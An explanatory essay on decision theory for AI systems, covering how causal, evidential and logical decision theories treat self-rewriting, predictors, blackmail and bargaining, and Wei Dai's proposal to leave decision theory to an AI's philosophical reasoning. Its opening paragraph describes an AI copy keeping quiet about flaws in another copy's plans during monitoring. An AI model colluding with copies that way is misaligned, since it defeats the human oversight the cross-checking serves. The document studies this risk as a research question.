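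Decision theory also has a more ordinary use, since developers may ask one copy of a model to check plans written by another. An EDT agent might keep quiet about flaws it finds, because its silence is evidence that other copies will keep quiet about flaws in its own plans. Anthropic researchers cited this concern as a reason for testing language models on versions of Newcomb's problem, and found that the models tended to take one box. In a later discussion, one participant said that questions about decision theory came up in nearly every conversation about AI safety. Another replied that people needed only the basic points for those conversations, not a new theory. The first answered that intelligent people still disagreed about the basic points, but doubted that thinking harder would bring a quick breakthrough.

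A machine-learning researcher found Bensinger's explanation sensible but had a different reason for working on something else. Updateless decision theory does little to explain AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and the researcher expected the same of the first powerful AIs. The researcher thought people could make those AIs safe by more direct methods, then use them to help finish the theory before building anything much more capable. Someone else pointed out that older theories, including CDT and probability theory, had contributed a great deal to systems like AlphaGo. The newer work might do the same, but only if it succeeded soon enough to influence the designs.

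### MIRI's later priorities

MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. By December 2020, Soares judged that this push had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support Agent Foundations on a small scale, but in 2023 it made policy and public communication its top priorities, ahead of research. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that governments had become more willing to listen.

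According to comments on a June newsletter from MIRI (2024), former members were looking for a new institution to host Agent Foundations. They had set up a network but received little funding, and researchers were mostly applying for grants individually. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee said that, in their personal view, the Agent Foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency.

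MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026) describes its work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the dangers of frontier AI and the need for a global halt. Recent items on MIRI's updates page include a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance, a workshop on technical governance and a news channel called AI StopWatch, none of which is about decision theory.

MIRI wants a halt that would last until people understood these systems far better, which would also leave time to work on decision theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares no longer think people should attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

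## The case for leaving it to the AI's philosophical reasoning

Cohen and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a CDT agent would pick a good replacement for CDT, but both assumed it would use CDT to pick one. Wei Dai thinks the best way to get an AI with the correct theory is instead to make it good at philosophical reasoning about decision theory and motivated to follow its conclusions. Such an AI would compare theories as human philosophers do, for instance by inventing test cases and answering objections.

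### Judging by a theory and judging by argument

Suppose a CDT agent will play Newcomb's problem twice tomorrow, once against each of two predictors who never make mistakes. The first predictor scanned the agent's code yesterday and could foresee any changes the agent would make to it. The second will scan the code tonight. Today the agent can install either program A, which takes one box in both games, or program B, which takes one box against the second predictor and both boxes against the first.

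Let p be the probability that yesterday's predictor put in her million. The agent can't change p now, but it can still influence tonight's scan.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| **Value by CDT's calculation** | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,001,000 |
| **Actual winnings of agents that install it** | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The agent answers B when asked which program would cause the best results, because B yields $1,000 more. If someone asks the same agent which decision theory is correct, it can also consider that the two games differ only in the date of the scan, and that agents that install A end up with nearly twice as much money. The agent might conclude that the date shouldn't matter and that CDT is wrong to give it any weight. It might instead agree with Burgess that the date does matter, because only a choice made before the scan can affect what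 is in the boxes. Dai's proposal doesn't guarantee either conclusion, but it lets the agent change its mind in response to the arguments.

The example also shows why Dai asks for motivation as well as competence. An agent could become convinced that LDT is correct but keep using CDT to choose its programs. It would then install B, because A is still $1,000 worse by CDT's calculation. Its builders would have to make sure that its philosophical conclusions determined which program it installed.

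Dai calls this a "metaphilosophical" approach, after metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works. This approach can draw on the same research as settling decision theory first. For instance, someone who becomes less confused about commitment races could use that understanding to write a better theory and install it in an AI. Under the metaphilosophical approach, researchers would instead study how people become less confused about such things and teach an AI to do the same.

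### Why not finish the theory first?

Dai doubts that people will solve all the relevant problems before AI takes off, because progress has been so slow. Forty years passed between Nozick's paper on Newcomb's problem and Dai's proposal of updateless decision theory, and philosophers still disagree about how many boxes to take. In a discussion of his post *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), Dai says that decision theory seems more tractable to him than many other philosophical problems, because a good theory has to solve so many puzzles at once that progress is easier to recognize. He admits that the lack of clear progress in recent years counts against this view.

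Even a theory that looked finished might contain mistakes. Nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and any definition might itself be flawed. Researchers can only keep searching for flaws, and they can't rule them out however long they search. The flaws Dai has in mind include weaknesses in how an agent cooperates or negotiates, and in how quickly and cleverly it makes commitments.

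Dai therefore thinks that using a superhuman amount of computation for anything except philosophy is potentially dangerous. Extra computing power won't correct a fixed theory, so he would rather use it to look for mistakes in the theory, at least until the AI concludes through its own philosophical reasoning that it should do something else.

One commenter replied that an AI able to find and fix every flaw in its decision theory would be a solution to decision theory, so Dai was asking for the thing he thought too hard. Dai accepted this description but thought his route was easier, just as someone who has to factor a large number does better to look for a factoring algorithm than to try divisors by hand.

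The same commenter pointed out that an AI with flaws on its first day is good enough if it will repair itself within a hundred years and nobody exploits it in the meantime. This makes Dai's goal easier to reach than a perfect theory, but his plan, like the argument from self-improvement, depends on the AI having time to repair itself.

The commenter also asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove its flaws if nobody could check that it had none. The worry seems to apply equally to the AI's way of doing philosophy, which might be flawed too. Dai answers with the idea of a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. Pressing a calculator's square-root key repeatedly takes any positive number to 1, so every positive number is in the basin of 1. Dai guesses that the correct way of doing philosophy has a bigger basin than the correct decision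 theory, so a method that starts out somewhat wrong could still correct itself. As evidence, he says that people clearly don't already use a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one, but that their way of doing philosophy plausibly will lead them to a correct way of doing it.

This evidence is thin. Nobody knows the correct way to do philosophy, so nobody can tell whether people are getting closer to it. But if Dai is right about the basins, small errors in the AI's reasoning matter less than small errors in an installed theory.

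### Can a program find an answer its builders don't know?

Dai wondered why the institute Yudkowsky founded had not adopted a view like his, and found a reason in a comment Yudkowsky wrote in 2012. Yudkowsky was sceptical of any plan to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its builders couldn't answer themselves. He didn't think this impossible in principle, but he objected that builders who have no idea how to solve a problem have no basis for claiming that their program will solve it correctly.

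Yudkowsky thinks philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the right answer, whereas some mathematical problems are clear but need more calculation than one person could do in a lifetime. Someone who knew the procedure for a philosophical problem could probably work out the answer with relatively little computing power. He asked readers to imagine being told that a program would solve free will after a thousand years of processor time. That claim would invite suspicion, and so would the claim that a program will print the correct decision theory. Programmers who can't say what would make LDT right and CDT wrong would have trouble explaining why they trusted the program's output.

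In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai argues for the opposite view. He suggests that philosophy may be a way of solving any kind of problem, but such a slow one that people do best to use it to find faster methods. They use it to look for a decision theory, which can then handle individual decisions, rather than philosophising about each one. On this account, finding the right theory might take far more thinking than anyone has yet done, even if people are already approaching it correctly.

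He contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute. A philosophical dispute may remain unsettled after any fixed number of rounds of argument. In the dispute over Newcomb's problem, for example, each side has kept finding new replies to the other for more than fifty years.

Dai compares this to a theoretical computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier output. The computer counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its final output is correct, even if it never switches itself off. An observer could not know whether the current output was final, so a machine that had displayed "CDT" for forty years might still replace it.

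This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. If people are already following a workable procedure when they argue about decision theory, builders could have an AI carry it out faster without knowing in advance what it will conclude. They would still need to know that the AI was following the same procedure, and Dai agrees that nobody can yet check this.

### What the builders would have to write

Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) lists decision theory among the problems that must be solved to keep an AI from making bad decisions forever. One option it describes is for builders to solve these problems themselves and program in the answers, which would require them to foresee every philosophical problem the AI will ever meet. They already know that an AI's ability to be copied complicates decision theory, but they may have missed similar problems.

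Builders could instead have the AI consult the minds of human philosophers, perhaps by simulating them. The builders wouldn't need to understand how the philosophers reach their conclusions. Dai worries that the AI might need superhuman abilities before it could run the simulations. In that case, nobody could safely test the AI beforehand, and it would be acting in the world before the philosophers had told it anything.

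A commenter proposed testing the simulated philosophers in advance and giving the AI only the tasks of protecting them and carrying out their conclusions. The philosophers could then take as long as they liked. Builders could leave them most of philosophy, but not all of decision theory. The commenter listed it among the things builders would still have to solve first, because the AI needs some way of choosing actions while it waits. He thought mistakes in decision theory would be harder to detect than mistakes in the simulation.

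Dai thinks the most promising option is to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm. Few people have tried, so there is no strong evidence that it is beyond human ability. But there is no visible progress, and Dai has since said that people are still very far from understanding philosophy well enough to do it.

A more familiar idea is to train an AI on examples of human argument. Dai explains why this might fail by dividing philosophical reasoning into coming up with ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of what came before. Training an AI to evaluate arguments might not be too hard, since it could learn from published debates, such as how philosophers respond to "Why ain'cha rich?" But there are far fewer examples of someone coming up with a case as original as Newcomb's problem, and the changes in a philosopher's outlook over the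 years are mostly hidden. An AI could instead search through possible arguments for those its trained evaluator rates highest. Dai thinks this might work, but sees no good reason to be confident that leaving out the other two parts would be harmless. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, but agrees that the biggest difficulty is that people generally can't verify answers to philosophical questions.

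Another commenter suggested building several models of philosophical reasoning and improving them until they agreed with one another and with careful human reasoning. The models wouldn't all have to give the same answer, as long as each rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous. Dai replied that there might be classes of problems that every model gets wrong, and that nobody would test for them because nobody had thought of them yet. Decision theory has already had one such class. Before philosophers knew about Newcomb's problem, a set of test questions about rational choice could easily have left out predictors, and a CDT agent would have passed.

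### Bad philosophy

Dai sees a serious risk that an AI would reason badly and get decision theory wrong. He worries less that it would settle on CDT or son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as weakening its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long. This is reasonable, because the AI could read the published arguments against CDT. It would have no such help with a mistake that no human has noticed, and human supervisors would have trouble catching it.

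One reader of Dai's 2019 post said he was afraid of AI philosophy, and imagined an AI announcing that it had to kill everyone because of a new updateless theory that would take 25 billion years to explain. He also thought the plan was circular, because people would need a safe AI to work out decision theory and would need decision theory to make the AI safe. Dai didn't deny that he was passing the problem on. He wished the world would stop building advanced AI until people had researched every aspect of its safety, but he didn't expect that to happen. If people did build superintelligent AI, he expected them to need its help to keep philosophy from falling disastrously far behind other kinds of progress.

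So Dai recommends philosophical AI as the best choice in a bad situation. In 2013 he already thought people probably couldn't solve these problems with high confidence until they became significantly smarter. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't understand its nature, and that having aligned AIs do the thinking for them wouldn't by itself make things turn out well.

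### The attitudes an AI starts with

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about rational choice and acausal trade (cooperation between agents that can't interact and have to predict each other), made a related argument in 2025. He imagines two copies of an AI considering an acausal trade. The AI is aligned, safe from rivals and as good as possible at everything for which objective feedback exists. One copy suggests doing whatever the most reasonable decision theory recommends. The other asks what that means, so the first suggests having more copies think about it, which is what the two are already doing. They then decide to look up their developers' opinions and "idealize" them, but they don't know what that would involve.

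DiGiovanni argues that developers can train an AI on tasks where they can check the results, but no test shows which decision theory is best. An AI might perform superbly on every task they can check, and never seize power, yet still approach decision theory in a way that they would reject after careful thought. The first AIs that people defer to will shape the decisions of later AIs, so a bad starting attitude could persist. He warns that leaving all the thinking about these questions to AIs could result in "garbage in, garbage out".

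Telling an AI to use a particular theory wouldn't be enough to give it the right attitude. Two AIs could both accept EDT but disagree about what it means to decide to cooperate with distant agents. One might see the decision as a commitment to cooperate with everyone who makes the same commitment, while the other might see it as a single cooperative act. These two choices could be evidence of different things about the distant agents, so the AIs might act differently.

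Deferring to simulated humans might help, but DiGiovanni notes that someone would have to choose which humans to simulate, again without an objective test of who reasons best about such questions. Competition between AI developers could also spread philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merit.

Dai hopes that an AI's way of doing philosophy will correct itself if it starts out close enough to the right one. DiGiovanni's argument is a reason to work on that starting point rather than assume that an AI aligned in other respects will have the right one. He thinks that considering some of these questions in advance, even at a high level, might prevent bad starting points that later AIs wouldn't correct. He doesn't ask people to finish decision theory first, and he leaves open how much of this work they should do.

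## What a causal decision theorist turns itself into

An AI that chooses its next program using its current decision theory, without asking which theory is correct, becomes whatever that theory recommends. To see what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends, Soares and Fallenstein imagined a CDT agent with two chances to rewrite itself, one before someone copies it and one after. The agent takes the first chance, but if it misses that one, it turns down the second.

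### The four-step case

The agent is going to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. As before, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Events happen in this order:

1. The agent can rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves.
4. They play one round.

At step 1 there is still only one program. As in the simpler version of this case, CDT recommends rewriting it to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change.

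Now suppose the agent missed this chance, perhaps because it learned about the game too late. At step 3 the copy already exists, so the agent can't change the copy's code by changing its own. CDT recommends defecting, as in the ordinary dilemma against a copy, so the agent leaves its own code unchanged. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1 point.

At both steps, the agent has the same preferences and knows that the copy is identical to it. But at step 1 the agent's choice will affect the copy's program, and by step 3 it no longer can, so CDT treats the program as fixed.

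Soares and Fallenstein don't claim that causal reasoning always goes wrong after the copying. A programmer who could alter just one of the two players at that point should make that player defect, since the other's behavior wouldn't change. The agent at step 3 reasons as if it were that programmer, even though its decision, unlike the programmer's, is duplicated in the other room.

### Optimization targets

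Soares and Fallenstein describe this change as a drift in the agent's optimization target. The agent's preferences stay the same, but the target also includes its method of imagining other choices. That method holds fixed everything the agent can't affect, and the agent can affect less as time passes. At step 1 the agent is trying to get the copy's program right, but at step 3 it treats that program as fixed.

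The agent can foresee this drift at step 1. It calculates then that its later self will choose badly, so it has a reason to restrict that later self's choices.

The general result is that at any time t, CDT tells an agent to adopt the policy that is best by causal reasoning done at t, and to follow it from then on. A policy here is a plan that gives an act for each thing the agent might observe. In the notation used earlier for CDT, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

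E_t[U | do(install π)]

where E_t is the expected value given what the agent believes at t.

An agent that installs this policy becomes updateless about whatever it observes later, which protects it from a blackmailer who reads its new code. But the calculation treats as fixed everything the installation can't affect, including what other people have already learned about the agent, and the installed policy preserves that assumption permanently.

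### The 7am cutoff

Arbital describes a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. At 9am, a predictor who is never wrong fills Newcomb's boxes, using a scan of the agent taken at either 6am or 8am. An 8am scan captures whatever code the agent installed at 7am, so the installation causes the prediction. A 6am scan captures the old code, from which the predictor can work out exactly what the agent will install, but the installation doesn't cause her prediction. In the 6am case, the agent therefore assigns the same probability q to her foreseeing one-boxing whatever it installs, and calculates that taking both boxes will earn it an extra $1,000.

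Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds a case in which the agent builds a separate successor and the predictor examines only the original agent. The predictor deduces what successor the agent would build and how that successor would choose.

| What the predictor examined | CDT's value for installing one-boxing | CDT's value for installing two-boxing | What son-of-CDT takes | What it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
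| The new program, at 8am | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| The old program, at 6am | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Only the parent, before it built the successor | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The successor's choice depends on where the predictor's information came from, not on when she makes the prediction. If she copied the parent's code at 6am and waited a year before using it to work out what the successor will do, the successor would still take both boxes. If she instead found the successor's code in the parent's memory after the rewrite, her knowledge would be an effect of the rewrite, so the successor would take one box.

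The agent can install a single rule at 7am without knowing which problems are coming. Arbital summarizes this rule as following LDT for correlations that form after 7am and CDT for correlations that formed before. Under this rule, son-of-CDT cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a clone that split off from it after 7am and defects against one that split off at 6am. The older clone also rewrites itself into the same program at 7am, yet both defect even though each knows the other is identical.

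According to Arbital, every program that son-of-CDT goes on to build will keep the same cutoff. Suppose that cutoff is 7am, and at 10am son-of-CDT considers a successor with a 10am cutoff. That successor would take both boxes from the predictor who scanned at 8am and win $1,000, while son-of-CDT would win $1,000,000. A successor that followed LDT without any cutoff would give up $1,000 against the predictor who scanned at 6am and, judged from 7am, gain nothing in return, so son-of-CDT prefers its own rule to either successor's.

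An agent that remained a CDT agent until 10am would have a 10am cutoff, so it would keep losing to anyone who had scanned it before then. Rewriting itself earlier would move the cutoff back, but no further than the moment the agent first exists. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who bases a prediction on a person's DNA at birth. At every moment after that, CDT recommends that the person plan to take both boxes.

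### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a problem they call Retro Blackmail to show what the cutoff can cost. It changes the earlier case of the stock-trading AI and the virus in one respect. The researcher now has the AI's original source code, and the AI can rewrite itself after he has taken the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. Once the virus is out, the AI again loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses. The researcher knows that the AI can rewrite itself before he decides, so his prediction must account for this.

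The AI considers a patch that would make it refuse to pay. Using the stolen code, the researcher works out whether the AI would install the patch. If it would, he has nothing to gain and doesn't release the virus. CDT treats his prediction as fixed and compares these losses:

| | Researcher predicts the patch | Researcher predicts no patch |
|---|---|---|
| **AI installs the patch** | $0 | $150 million |
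| **AI declines the patch** | $0 | $100 million |

By this calculation, the patch never helps and may cost the AI $50 million. Let s be the probability that the researcher predicts the patch. The AI's expected loss, in millions, is 150 × (1 − s) with the patch and 100 × (1 − s) without it, so declining saves 50 × (1 − s). If the AI is certain that the stolen code would decline the patch, s is zero and the AI would pay anything less than $50 million to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein give the figure as $49 million. They add that the amount depends on what the AI believes about its simulated copy, which depends on how someone draws the causal graph. If the AI were sure that the copy would accept the patch, it would be indifferent between accepting and declining.

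Because the researcher predicts correctly, only two of the four cells can occur. An AI that installs the patch loses nothing, while one that declines it loses $100 million, or $149 million if it also paid $49 million to avoid the patch.

Refusing the patch would make sense if the AI's developers were going to impose it without warning and the researcher, who had only the stolen code, didn't foresee this. He would release the virus expecting to collect, and the patched AI would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The CDT agent reasons as if the researcher were equally unable to foresee its own decision about the patch, even though he stole the code that makes that decision.

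Rewriting itself before the theft wouldn't protect the agent either. In the earlier virus case, an agent that expected the theft could commit itself to refusing, because the researcher was going to read the rewritten code. Here he reads the agent's original code, perhaps from an old backup, and nothing the agent does once it is running can change what he reads. For the same reason, making CDT updateless doesn't help.

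An LDT agent installs the patch because it expects the researcher's model of it to reach the same decision. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an algorithm of this family that needs no patch. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a mathematical proof that some policy leads to each one. The best outcome here is losing nothing. Since the researcher is predicting this same algorithm, the algorithm can prove that if it refuses, he never releases the virus, so it refuses even when it can't rewrite itself.

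### How much of this is proved

The calculations in the four-step case and in Retro Blackmail are short and easy to check. The general claim about time t is less formal. Soares and Fallenstein state it in a sentence, illustrate it with examples and conclude that they have shown self-modifying CDT agents would not reach a satisfactory theory. They don't define a class of environments or prove what a CDT agent would install in all of them. Arbital more cautiously describes the 7am rule as what logical decision theorists think son-of-CDT generally turns out to be.

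The cutoff in the general claim follows almost directly from the definition of CDT. An agent that can install any policy, and evaluates each installation by its effects, will install the policy with the best effects. Those effects can't include anything that happened before the installation.

The premises assume, though, that someone has already drawn the agent's causal graph, which is an unsolved problem for a real AI. Describing son-of-CDT's later behaviour as LDT is also only as exact as the definition of LDT. The paper's most precise version of LDT is the proof-searching algorithm, which requires a machine that can always tell whether a proof exists. No real computer can do this. The algorithm can also give the wrong answer about very simple agents. If it can prove that an agent will never take some option, then any statement about what would follow from that option counts as true, including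 that it would have the best possible outcome.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, argues that the field lacks a shared modelling language and proposes one based on structural equations, a standard tool in causal inference. He measures a theory's performance by how well people would do if someone enforced it across a whole population, for example through education. He shows that a new theory he introduces, "personal decision theory", is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. Imposing a theory on people resembles installing a program, but the educator is not part of the population, whereas the agent in Retro Blackmail is choosing its own program and someone has already predicted that choice.

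### Is there only one son-of-CDT?

Some readers have doubted that a CDT agent would build this cutoff into its successor. Suppose the agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible. A successor that followed LDT in every case would get the million even from the predictor who scanned at 6am, and could spend it on paperclips. It seems odd that the agent would write an exception that makes its successor poorer.

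CDT doesn't count that million as an effect of the 7am choice. The agent can agree that agents without the exception end up richer, but it attributes their wealth to the code they had at 6am. From 7am onward, the exception looks to it like a free $1,000. The objection does succeed if the predictor examines the agent again whenever it hands control to a successor. The handover would then cause a new prediction, so the agent would want a successor that takes one box.

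The outcome also depends on which programs the agent can choose from. If it could only keep CDT or install LDT without exceptions, it would compare a gain of $999,000 from each predictor who scans later with a loss of $1,000 to each who scanned earlier. It would install LDT unless it expected to meet at least 999 times as many predictors who scanned earlier as predictors who scan later. The cutoff appears when the agent can write its successor in as much detail as it likes.

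A more lasting difficulty is that an environment can reward programs for something other than their choices. If a CDT agent expected the predictor who pays only alphabetical choosers to inspect its code after 7am, it might well turn itself into an alphabetical chooser. Another environment might penalise any program with a 7am cutoff. "Son-of-CDT" is therefore best understood as whatever program a particular CDT agent would install, given its beliefs about the future. The 7am rule describes that program when payoffs depend only on what the successor does and what others predict it will do. An LDT agent would have the same reason to become an alphabetical chooser, so this difficulty isn't specific to CDT.

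An agent may also be unsure which side of the cutoff a correlation falls on. Suppose a predictor has a 6am scan of the agent and will make a fresh one at 8am with probability r. At 7am the agent calculates that installing one-boxing gains $1,000,000 × r and costs $1,000, so it installs it if r is above 0.1%. In Retro Blackmail, let r be the probability that the researcher will check the AI's current code before acting. If he checks, the patch saves $100 million. If he doesn't, and the AI is sure that the stolen code would decline, the patch costs $50 million. The AI therefore installs the patch if 100r is greater than 50(1 − r), or when r is above one third. The cutoff still matters, but a CDT agent that merely suspects someone will update their information may behave much as an LDT agent would.

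### An agent that might be the prediction

All these calculations assume that the agent knows it isn't a simulation. Neal argued that a participant whose thoughts the predictor simulates can't know this, and that CDT then recommends taking one box because the participant's choice may determine whether that box is filled. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about where it is would always choose the policy that EDT rates best in advance.

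They start with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. One-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000. The agent can picture the predictor tossing a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and does what the simulation indicates. The agent then has to decide how likely it is to be the simulation. Philosophers disagree about such questions. Some would say one quarter, because the coin is equally likely to land either way and on tails the agent is equally likely to be either version. Others would say one third, because there are three equally likely positions for it to be in: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. With one third, CDT puts the advantage of one-boxing at

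⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

With one quarter the advantage is $249,250, so the agent takes one box on either view.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach works for a wide class of problems, those in which the other party behaves as if it had sampled the agent's choice a finite number of times and then reacted to the results. In these problems, CDT permits the policy that looks best in advance, provided the agent assigns its beliefs by the method that gave one third. They extend the result to other cases in which the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. If that behaviour can jump suddenly, there are problems in which no reasonable set of beliefs about where the agent is will always lead CDT to permit that policy.

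Even where the result applies, CDT may permit other policies too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with her memory of the first decision erased, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore thinks there is a 6/7 chance that she is one of the six simulations. CDT permits her to defect for certain, to cooperate about 36% of the time or to cooperate about 88% of the time. Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy to choose in advance, worth about 2.19 points on average. Cooperating 36% of the time is the worst, worth about 1.68. Once Dorothea expects to follow any of the three, she has no causal reason to abandon it, so an agent could settle on the wrong one.

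Neal's paper gives an example where the best policy is also random. The predictor runs three simulations of the participant and follows the majority. The participant does best by taking one box about 99.983% of the time, which earns an average of $1,000,000.08. Someone planning in advance can arrive at this policy, and so can a CDT agent that doesn't know whether it is the real participant or one of the simulations. The extra eight cents comes from occasionally taking the $1,000 when the choices of the other three versions have probably led the predictor to fill the box.

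The same reasoning would change the result in Retro Blackmail. Suppose the researcher makes his prediction by running the stolen code, and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be the real AI or the simulation. If it is the simulation, installing the patch stops the researcher from releasing the virus and saves the real AI at least $100 million. If it is the real AI, the patch costs at most $50 million. The expected gain is at least ½ × $100 million − ½ × $50 million = $25 million, so the AI installs the patch. A CDT agent that thought this way at 7am would have much less reason to write a cutoff into its successor.

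This requires the simulation to care about the real AI's money, which is a smaller assumption for an AI than for a person if the AI's goals concern the world and not itself. It also requires the AI to be unable to tell whether it is the real AI or the simulation. An AI that can see today's news knows it isn't a simulation that someone ran last year. The researcher might also run no simulation and instead deduce what the AI will do by reading its code. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could identify with such a prediction anyway, since the prediction matches its behaviour, but many causal decision theorists would reject this.

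A CDT agent that accepts the suggestion still reasons differently from an LDT agent. It believes that it is either making the real choice or determining the prediction, whereas an LDT agent treats itself as doing both at once. To make a CDT agent choose as an LDT agent would, engineers would have to make sure it held the right beliefs about where it might be, because its decision theory alone wouldn't supply them.

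### Plans that cover two choices

Ahmed devised a puzzle called Newcomb insurance, which shows CDT disagreeing with itself even when the only prediction was made before either of the agent's choices. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75. A bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

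| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet right** | $125 | −$75 |
| **One box, bet wrong** | $75 | $75 |
| **Two boxes, bet right** | $25 | $25 |
| **Two boxes, bet wrong** | $175 | −$25 |

The predictor is very reliable, so when the time comes to bet, a CDT agent bets that she was right. Knowing it will do so, it takes one box if it thinks she predicted one, and two if it thinks she predicted two. Either way, another plan would pay $50 more whatever she predicted. "Two boxes, bet wrong" beats "one box, bet right" by that amount, and so does "one box, bet wrong" over "two boxes, bet right".

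Ahmed uses this against the standard argument for two-boxing, which is that nobody should choose an option when they know another would have left them better off. He argues that if CDT agents break that rule over a series of choices, they can't appeal to it against EDT in a single choice.

Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that, under the rule, an agent should make the most of its present situation, and that it controls only its present choice. It should treat its future choices like those of another person. Two people who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone. In the same way, an agent deciding how many boxes to take can't also decide how it will bet. Schwarz accepts that this is strange, because the agent's desires and its beliefs about the world needn't change between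 the two choices. He still thinks the agent should take one box and then bet that the prediction was correct, for an expected payoff of about $125.

Neal doubts that the puzzle could arise without science fiction. An agent choosing between the two plans that end in "bet wrong" would keep changing its mind. When it leaned towards two boxes, it would expect the predictor to have foreseen this and would prefer one box, but leaning towards one box would make it prefer two again. Many participants would probably reason like this, and a predictor working from general facts about them couldn't reliably foresee where they would stop. If the predictor simulated their thoughts instead, Neal argues, CDT and EDT would both recommend a sensible choice.

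Schwarz's reply works less well for a program that can rewrite itself. If it can install a complete plan after the prediction but before choosing a box, it controls both choices and has to treat them as a single decision. It won't install "one box, bet right", because "two boxes, bet wrong" pays $50 more whatever was predicted. On Schwarz's analysis of the combined decision, the agent can't settle on any plan, and its state of indecision is worth only $75, while an agent that couldn't rewrite itself could expect about $125. Being able to rewrite itself before the prediction would do no harm. The agent would see that installing "one box, bet right" causes the predictor to expect one box, so it would install that plan and collect the $125.

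## Whether the remaining flaw can be exploited

Son-of-CDT can protect itself from predictors who gather their information after its cutoff. Its remaining weakness harms it only if others can use information from before the cutoff against it. Yudkowsky claimed in his 2018 exchange with Cohen that they could. He said that an LDT agent could take everything a CDT agent had, or nearly all the gains from any trade between them, and that the CDT agent's successors would be just as vulnerable.

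### Dividing ten dollars

Yudkowsky's example was the Ultimatum Game, which the economist Polachek says Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. An experimenter provides $10 for two players to divide. The Proposer offers a split, and the Responder accepts or refuses it. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play only once.

A CDT Responder accepts even one cent, because accepting makes it a cent richer. A Proposer that knows this offers one cent and keeps $9.99. An EDT Responder accepts too, because once it has seen the offer, its answer is no longer evidence about what the offer will be.

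An LDT Responder takes into account that the Proposer may have predicted its answers before making an offer. Against a CDT Proposer, its best policy is to refuse anything below $9.99. The Proposer foresees this and offers $9.99, because that leaves it one cent and a lower offer would leave it nothing. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) works through the same case in whole dollars, with the CDT Proposer giving away $9.

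The game models bargains in which neither side can deal with anyone else. If a car is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer, they have $3,000 to divide. An LDT buyer that predictably refused to pay more than $5,001 would get $2,999 of that from a CDT seller.

People don't play like CDT agents. In results that Yudkowsky cites, Responders accepted an even split 96% of the time but an offer of $1 only 20% of the time. A Proposer facing them would average 0.96 × $5 = $4.80 by offering $5 but only 0.20 × $9 = $1.80 by offering $1, so the Responders' willingness to lose a dollar protects them from low offers.

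Yudkowsky suggests a similar defence for Proposers, who should offer $9 at most 55% of the time to a program designed to refuse anything less. The program then averages at most $4.95, which is less than an even split, so nobody gains by designing it. A CDT Proposer won't do this, because once the program exists, offering less than $9 only loses the Proposer a dollar. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived from first principles how two LDT agents would divide the money.

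### How a successor inherits the weakness

Cohen asked why a CDT agent with enough of a head start couldn't replace itself with something unexploitable. Yudkowsky answered that the LDT agent would ignore the attempt and the CDT agent would predict this.

A simplified case shows why. A CDT agent is choosing a successor to play Proposer against an LDT Responder. A "yielding" successor will offer the smallest amount the Responder accepts. A "firm" successor will never offer more than $5. The LDT agent has the parent's original code and has already used it to decide between demanding $9.99 and accepting $5. The parent's side would receive:

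| | LDT agent demands $9.99 | LDT agent accepts $5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Yielding successor** | $0.01 | $5 |
| **Firm successor** | $0 | $5 |

1. The parent holds the LDT agent's policy fixed, because building a successor can't change what the LDT agent concluded from the old code.
2. It compares the two rows. The firm successor never earns more and may earn a cent less, so the parent builds the yielding one.
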